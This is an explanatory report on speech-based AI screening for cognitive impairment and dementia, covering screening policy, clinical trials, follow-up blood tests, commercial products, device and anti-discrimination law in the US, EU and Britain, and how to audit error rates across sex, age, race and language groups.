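The USPSTF has neither endorsed nor opposed screening, because in 2020 it found too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms for people over 65 with no recognised symptoms. It is working on an update and published a research plan, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults*, in June 2025, but it didn't meet to consider recommendations between March 2025 and November 2026. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) lists cervical cancer, alcohol use and depression around childbirth among the November topics, but not cognitive screening. The decision also matters commercially, because most American insurers must pay in full for any service that receives one of the two highest grades.

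Both positions concern people without recognised symptoms, so neither rules out a speech test for someone who goes to a doctor with memory problems. A free test on a website falls between these two cases. Its users have chosen to take it, often because they are worried, but no doctor has judged that they need it.

American practice already goes further than the official advice. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, covers an annual wellness visit that includes a check for cognitive impairment. *Annual wellness visits, cognitive function, and early dementia diagnosis* (Grover and Burt, 2026) describes a study in which people who attended these visits were more likely to have mild cognitive impairment identified sooner. People who attend may also be quicker to report problems, so the visits may not fully explain the difference.

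*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* provides stronger evidence that software can increase diagnoses. The trial included 5,325 patients at nine American health centres that serve poorer communities. Some centres combined a short questionnaire with an algorithm that searches medical records for signs of dementia. At these centres, the odds of a new dementia diagnosis within a year were 31 percent higher than at centres providing usual care. If 4 in 100 patients would normally receive a diagnosis, this would raise the number to about 5.

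More diagnoses benefit patients only if they are correct, and counting diagnoses in medical records can't show whether they are. This is particularly important here because 55 percent of the patients were African American and 16 percent Hispanic (Boustani, 2025, *Digital Detection of Dementia (D Cubed) Trials*). The extra diagnoses could mean that doctors recognised dementia in people they used to overlook, but some could also be misdiagnoses of healthy people with little schooling. Examining a sample of the newly diagnosed patients with biomarkers and a full assessment would help to distinguish correct diagnoses from mistaken ones.

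Other American trials address different gaps. COADS, whose protocol is *Examining the benefits and harms of Alzheimer's disease screening for family members*, was designed to enrol 1,800 pairs of older adults and relatives and to measure the relatives' quality of life. After a positive result, it compares giving people only a list of local services with referring them to a care programme. This comparison is useful for speech tools because a website can easily provide a list but cannot easily refer people to a care programme. The eRADAR trial uses medical records to identify people at high risk and invites only them (Hsu, Greenwood-Hickman and colleagues, 2025, *Patient and Care Partner Reactions to a Primary Care Brain Health Visit*). This should raise the share of positive results that are correct, if the records predict risk equally well for every group.

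### Blood tests as a second check

A blood test could catch many of the false alarms from a speech tool. It measures traces of amyloid and tau, which don't depend on how someone talks. If a person flagged by the software has normal levels, Alzheimer's is an unlikely cause, and the doctor can look for others. If the levels are abnormal, a brain scan or a spinal fluid sample can confirm the result. Both methods have a sensitivity and specificity above 90 percent, according to *Characteristics of Study Design and Statistical Analysis in OCT-Based Studies of Neurodegeneration*.

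In the earlier example, the tool wrongly flagged 13 percent of healthy people in one group of 10,000 and 33 percent in the other. This example uses the same groups and assumes that AD causes every impairment, and that everyone the tool flags then has a blood test for the proteins with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity. Some healthy older people also have these proteins in their brains, so the last row assumes that a quarter of the healthy people do.

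| | Tool flags 13% of healthy people | Tool flags 33% of healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged by the tool | 800 | 800 |
| Healthy people flagged by the tool | 1,170 | 2,970 |
| Patients still positive after the blood test | 720 | 720 |
| Healthy people still positive, if none have the proteins | 117 | 297 |
| Healthy people still positive, if a quarter have them | 351 | 891 |

The blood test removes between 70 and 90 percent of the false alarms in both groups, but the second group still has about two and a half times as many as the first. The test also misses 80 patients in each group, and the 200 whom the speech tool had already missed never get a blood test.

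Most of the healthy people in the last row do have the proteins, so their blood results are mostly correct, but they aren't impaired, and some never will be. A doctor who sees a positive speech test and a positive blood test could easily diagnose early AD in an unimpaired person who speaks English as a second language and has amyloid in their brain. The doctor still needs to do a careful assessment, preferably in the person's first language, of how they manage in daily life. A normal blood result makes AD unlikely but doesn't rule out vascular or frontotemporal dementia.

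A follow-up blood test only helps people who can get one. In March 2026 a coalition of American dementia organisations asked members of Congress to support a bill that would allow Medicare to cover blood tests for dementia screening. The coalition warned in its letter that coverage could otherwise take many years, even after regulators approve a test (National Consumers League, 2026). The coalition campaigns for wider testing, so it has an interest in making this argument. Still, without coverage, people who can pay for a blood test can clear up a false alarm within weeks, while others may have to wait for a specialist. If the groups with the most false alarms also have the least access to blood tests, follow-up testing would widen the gap between groups instead of narrowing it.

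Blood tests also need to be checked for fairness. *Sex differences in the relationship of biomarker change to memory decline* points out that researchers have mostly assumed that a given biomarker level means the same thing in women and men. If it doesn't, a single cut-off for the blood test could cause the same problem that a single cut-off causes with memory scores.

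## Tools in use and the checks asked of them

At least one company already sells clinics a speech-based test for cognitive impairment, and researchers are trying others in drug trials, doctors' offices and patients' homes. The developers usually describe their software as an aid to clinicians rather than a diagnosis, which affects which laws apply. Patients also need to know how often the result is wrong for people like them, but this is much harder to find out.

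### Products and pilots

Canary Speech, an American company, released the current version of its cognitive health model in June 2026. A clinician records at least 40 seconds of a patient's conversation, in person or during a video call, and receives a result for MCI and AD 10 to 15 seconds later. In a registry run by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of hospitals and technology companies, Canary Speech (2026) calls the model clinical decision support for patients aged 50 and over. The clinician remains responsible for the diagnosis. In its marketing, Canary Speech presents the technology as a straightforward tool for screening in primary care, where false alarms matter more than they do when a doctor already suspects dementia.

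The registry entry lists certificates for data security and AI management, but none for diagnostic accuracy and no clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company's description of the model's purpose and directions for use includes no error rates by sex, age or language.

Hackensack Meridian Health's *Speech-derived Digital Biomarkers Study*, with Canary as a collaborating sponsor, compares the app's diagnoses with doctors' diagnoses in 150 people with MCI, AD or neither. Participants must be fluent in English, and the trial excludes people with "heavy accents" or other speech characteristics that would interfere with the analysis. Canary defines its target population by age, with no such exclusion, so the trial can't show how accurate the app is for some of the patients it is sold for. If 50 participants are healthy and the app correctly identifies 85 percent of them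 as healthy, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 92 percent. Estimates for each sex or age group would be less precise.

Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of AI Speech App To Compare Speech Measurements* tests whether the app's scores differ between impaired and healthy people. A difference in average scores would show that the scores are related to impairment, but not how many people the app would misclassify.

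The German company ki:elements supplies a test with a narrower purpose, the speech biomarker for cognition (SB-C). Several drug trials use it to pre-screen volunteers for MCI, according to König, Tröger and colleagues (2026) in *Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials*. Four of the researchers work for the company, and the paper states that SB-C is not a diagnostic tool. A false alarm at this stage mostly means another assessment for the volunteer. But if the test missed MCI more often in one group, fewer people from that group would get into the trials.

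Software could also analyse ordinary appointments in the background. In a June 2026 *JAMA Neurology* paper, Colonel and colleagues tested this using the sound of conversations between primary care patients and clinicians. Their model had a sensitivity of 68.2 percent and a specificity of 63.6 percent, and 30.4 percent of its positive results were correct, according to Medical Dialogues' *Voice Analysis During Primary Care Visits May Help Detect Undiagnosed Cognitive Impairment*. Psychiatric News reports that only 16 percent of positive results would be correct in a clinic where 10 percent of patients were impaired instead of 20 percent. These figures are probably a better guide to routine care than results from volunteers describing pictures.

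Consumer products make it harder to separate wellness claims from medical ones. Android Authority's *Samsung says Galaxy wearables will soon help detect early signs of dementia* (2026) describes features that track changes in speech, movement and daily activity to help families decide when to seek medical care. Counting steps is a wellness function, but a warning about dementia concerns a specific disease. Samsung announced the features in January, six months before it described a year-long study with the University of California, San Francisco, that uses its wearables to look for predictors of cognitive decline (Samsung, 2026). The announcement therefore came before this study could show which measurements are useful.

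Regulators have authorised other digital cognitive tests, but these approvals don't cover speech analysis. Linus Health (2024) obtained an EU certificate for a test that uses clock drawing and word recall. The FDA cleared VoxNeuro's software, which analyses brain waves, in August 2026. Meglio (2026), in *FDA Clears VoxNeuro's EEG-Based Cognitive Assessment Software*, reports that the clearance excludes stand-alone diagnosis and is for adults aged 18 to 70; many people with AD are older.

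More speech products are likely as better data become available. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation (ADDF) offers companies a dataset called SpeechDx, with speech, clinical and biomarker data from up to 2,000 people. Siemens Healthineers and Callyope have licensed it. ADDF considers the lack of such large multilingual datasets a barrier to validated tools. If half of a full sample of 2,000 were healthy and split equally among three languages, each language would have about 330 healthy speakers. That would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in specificity between two languages, but not between men and women who speak the same language.

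### What the law requires

The main device laws in the United States, the European Union and Britain require developers to support their claims with evidence, but don't set a maximum difference in error rates between groups. Anti-discrimination law mostly applies to the clinics that use the tools.

In the United States, software for diagnosing a disease is normally a medical device. Congress exempted some clinical decision support software in 2016, but only if clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation themselves and the software doesn't analyse certain medical images, signals or patterns. A program that looks for disease in a voice recording probably doesn't qualify, even if its developer calls it decision support. The FDA's policy for low-risk wellness products doesn't cover products claimed to detect dementia. But FDA rules allow some computerised cognitive tests to be sold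 without prior clearance, so selling an uncleared tool isn't necessarily illegal.

FDA guidance recommends that developers analyse results by sex, age, race and ethnicity. A draft from January 2025 recommends similar checks for devices that use AI. But guidance isn't binding, and a developer may do these analyses without publishing them.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, its rules have required clinics to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a decision support tool uses race, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It isn't clear how this applies to speech recordings, which have no field for national origin but may reveal it through the speaker's accent.

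Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that informs diagnosis generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must also have clinical evidence for the intended patients. The AI Act adds more specific duties, which will require developers of such devices to use sufficiently representative data, examine the data for bias and, where appropriate, state in the instructions how well the system works for particular groups.

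These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The AI Act originally set August 2027 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the requirements would no longer apply to them directly. In 2026, a European clinic that wants error rates by group therefore has to ask the developer for them.

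Great Britain has its own device regulations but also accepts products with the EU's CE mark. BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with ''CE mark''* reports that these products make up about 90 percent of the medical devices in use there, and that the British regulator proposed a long-term approach to them in February 2026. EU rules will therefore affect many tools in British clinics, although the AI Act doesn't apply there. Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits practices that put people of one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, and requires public bodies to consider equality when making decisions. An NHS clinic could therefore have to justify using a tool that wrongly flagged far more healthy people from one ethnic group, even if the tool met every device rule.

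### Reporting guidelines, applied to one study

Guidelines for researchers are more specific than the law. STANDING Together, published in December 2024, recommends that people who compile a health dataset document who is in it, who is missing and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. Researchers who use the data should identify groups at risk of worse results and test the model on each group. TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, covers studies of prediction models. It recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals for important groups and describing any steps taken to make the model fairer. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and adds items on the data, the AI system and possible bias to an older checklist.

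A researcher could follow all these guidelines and still produce a badly biased tool, but readers would be able to see the bias. The table applies the main questions to the SB-C study.

| Question | Answer in König and colleagues |
|---|---|
| What is the test for? | Pre-screening and monitoring, not diagnosis |
| Who took part? | 736 people in five European cohorts, with age, sex and education for each cohort |
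| Who is missing? | People not fluent in the study language, with seriously impaired hearing or with incomplete data |
| How certain are the results? | 95 percent intervals for AUC, sensitivity and specificity |
| Do the predicted risks match reality? | Not consistently |
| Does accuracy differ by sex, age or education? | No error rates by group in the article |
| How does the software calculate the score? | Types of feature described, but the full method is a company secret |

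König and colleagues took age, education and sex into account when they compared the average scores of impaired and unimpaired people. The difference between the groups remained, which is good evidence that the test measures more than age or schooling. But this comparison doesn't show whether the test flags more healthy women than healthy men as impaired.

The Swedish cohort could have provided a rough estimate of how specificity differs between the sexes. It includes 132 people with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. If 70 percent of them are women, as in the whole cohort, that is about 92 women and 40 men. With a specificity of around 70 percent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 17 percentage points. Only a very large gap would be detectable, but publishing the counts would let other researchers combine them with their own.

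One of the reported intervals also looks too narrow. When the researchers used SB-C to identify Swedish participants with abnormal amyloid, they found a sensitivity of 74 percent, with an interval from 72 to 78. This analysis seems to include about 110 people with abnormal amyloid, which would give an interval from about 65 to 81. The published interval would require around 800 such people, more than the whole study included.

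The study sensibly scores people against others who speak the same language. But the Swedish participants took the test on an app in a clinic, with staff available to help, while most of the others took it by phone. Any difference in accuracy between countries could come from the setting instead of the language. König and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that a risk prediction tool is ready for clinics.

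### Experience in seven countries

In *The collection of speech data for the assessment of cognition remotely* (Saunders, Haider and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Taiwan, Ghana, Colombia, Brazil, Greece, Britain and the United States describe the practical obstacles to collecting this data. In Taiwan, they found that models trained on limited Mandarin data may wrongly flag many people in the wider population. They base this warning on experience and give no rate, but the Mandarin recordings in PREPARE would lead one to expect the same problem, because they include no healthy speakers.

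Speech recognition and language analysis are still incomplete for Taiwanese and for Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. Many multilingual families also switch languages mid-conversation, and a program that expects only one language may then transcribe clear speech incorrectly. In Colombia, literacy affects performance on some tasks, so a reading test can partly measure schooling.

Other obstacles keep people from completing a test. Participants often have trouble with basic software, and many give up after several failed attempts. Some have asked their grandchildren to take the test for them, which could make an impaired person look healthy. In Britain, couples who share an email address can cause errors in systems designed to block repeat entries. People in Taiwan are wary of new technology because of online scams, while people in underserved parts of Brazil tend to prefer local care to remote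 services.

Speech tests could still reach people whom other tests don't. Cultural beliefs in Ghana make some people reluctant to give blood, so a voice recording may be more acceptable to them. In Taiwan, where people prefer to see a doctor in person, researchers have collected speech while patients wait for their appointments. Recording patients while they wait would also make it easier to control noise and help people who can't use the software.

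Saunders and colleagues propose simple remedies for several of these problems, such as writing instructions with the people who will use them, adding checks on the speaker's identity and lending out recording devices. They also recommend opt-out consent where appropriate, because few people join studies that require them to opt in. This could make the data more representative, but people who distrust the technology might have their voices used for research because they overlooked a form.

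### Planning fairness tests in advance

Zolnoori set out how to check for unequal accuracy before the final results were available, which makes it harder to report only the favourable comparisons. The researchers are recording three of each patient's ordinary visits with a nurse at VNS Health, a home care provider in New York. They plan to compare sensitivity, specificity and calibration by race, sex and age. If the model works less well for one group, they will try reweighting or different thresholds and then check again. The score is meant to prompt a referral, not a diagnosis.

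By July 2025 the study had 55 people with MCI or early dementia and 59 healthy controls. Just over half of the participants were Black, which makes the study much better suited than PREPARE to comparing races. But if the healthy group has the same proportion, it includes only about 33 Black and 26 White people. If specificity were 85 percent in both groups, the margin of error for the difference in specificity between them would be about 18 percentage points. Recruitment was still under way, and the planned comparison will need many more people.

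The definition of "healthy" may cause a bigger problem. Controls must score at least 26 on the MoCA and show no impairment on the interview-based Clinical Dementia Rating. People with early impairment are expected to score about 16 to 25, so a healthy patient who scores 23 fits neither definition. A clinician reviews each case, which may prevent some wrong labels for such patients, but excluding them would also bias the audit. The MoCA seems to misclassify healthy Black Americans more often than White ones, so the remaining Black controls would be an unusually high-scoring group, and the false positive rate among them could look lower than it would be in practice.

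In early tests, a model that used only the patient's speech had an AUC of 0.76. Adding the nurse's speech and the pattern of the conversation raised it to 0.86. Nurses may explain more to patients who are confused, but they may also talk differently to people who are hard of hearing or whom they expect to be confused. The model could then repeat a nurse's bias. Zolnoori acknowledges that a nurse's style and workload can affect these measurements. Comparing error rates by race with and without the nurse's speech would show whether adding it makes the model less accurate for any group.

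The study includes only patients who can talk with their nurse in English, so it can't test accuracy for the others.

### A sequence of checks

*REMOTE‐AD* describes an expert group that is developing standards for remote cognitive tests. Researchers and regulators have already proposed most of the checks a clinic would need, and some must be done before others.

The clinic should start by testing the tool on local patients. Zolnoori recommends validating models in other regions and at other care providers to find out when they need recalibration, and Saunders and colleagues want local norms and comparisons with brain scans or spinal fluid. This would show whether a tool works only for people like those in its training data. But few clinics have enough healthy people and patients in each group to detect a 10-point gap, so most would have to pool their results. Validation also leaves out people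 who never finish the test. Most users in the BrainGuide pilot dropped out, so clinics should count unfinished tests by group.

For those who do finish, the clinic needs separate counts of missed patients and false alarms in each group, with an interval around each rate. TRIPOD+AI and Zolnoori's protocol both broadly support this. Separate counts reveal differences that an average can hide, but they can't correct a wrong diagnosis in the reference data.

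If the error rates differ, the AUC helps show whether a new threshold could fix the problem, as Gulzar and colleagues proposed. In the SB-C study, for example, the researchers chose a cut-off for abnormal amyloid using the Scottish participants and then applied it to three cohorts.

| Cohort | AUC | People with abnormal amyloid flagged | People with normal amyloid cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0.69 | 50% | 77% |
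| Scotland | 0.56 | 60% | 66% |
| Sweden | 0.74 | 74% | 64% |

The test cleared almost the same share of people in Scotland and Sweden, but the Scottish AUC is close to chance, so no cut-off would make the test very useful for this purpose there. The AUCs for Barcelona and Sweden are similar, but the test flagged fewer people in Barcelona, whether or not their amyloid was abnormal. A different cut-off for Barcelona could reduce that difference. The samples are small, and the interval around the Scottish AUC runs from 0.34 to 0.74. An AUC also doesn't show why a test works badly for a group. Comparing the features a model relies on in each group may help explain this, provided the model works in both.

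Good results may still come from the wrong cues. One easy check is to run the model on silence alone, as did the researchers who predicted the diagnosis from the silent parts of the Pitt recordings. Saunders and colleagues suggest having every participant read the same paragraph and noting which device each one used, so that researchers can compare sound quality. These checks would detect a noisy room or an unusual microphone, but they could miss shortcuts based on the speaker's age. Comparing the model with one given only age and sex, as Shukla and colleagues did, would help to find those.

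A person then needs to assess anyone with a positive result. Canary requires human review, and Colonel and colleagues suggest a short test such as the MoCA. The choice of test matters. CognoMemory's models flagged 33 percent of healthy multilingual speakers, and 47.5 percent of largely the same volunteers failed the MoCA. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, about 16 percent of healthy multilingual speakers would fail both tests. With the RUDAS instead of the MoCA, about 1 percent would. The real figures are probably higher, because someone with limited English is more likely to fail both. Reviewing only positive results also doesn't help patients whom the software has wrongly cleared.

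The patients a tool misses are also the hardest to find after its release. British and EU device rules require manufacturers to monitor products in use, which could reveal a sudden rise in false alarms after a change to the speech recognition software. But clinics usually follow up only the people a tool flags. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of them impaired, with a tool that has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 85 percent. The tool clears 785 people, including 20 who are impaired. If the clinic fully assessed 200 of the 785 at random, it would find about five of those 20. That is too few to compare men with women or one language group with another, so clinics would need to combine their results over several years or assess many more of the people the tool clears.
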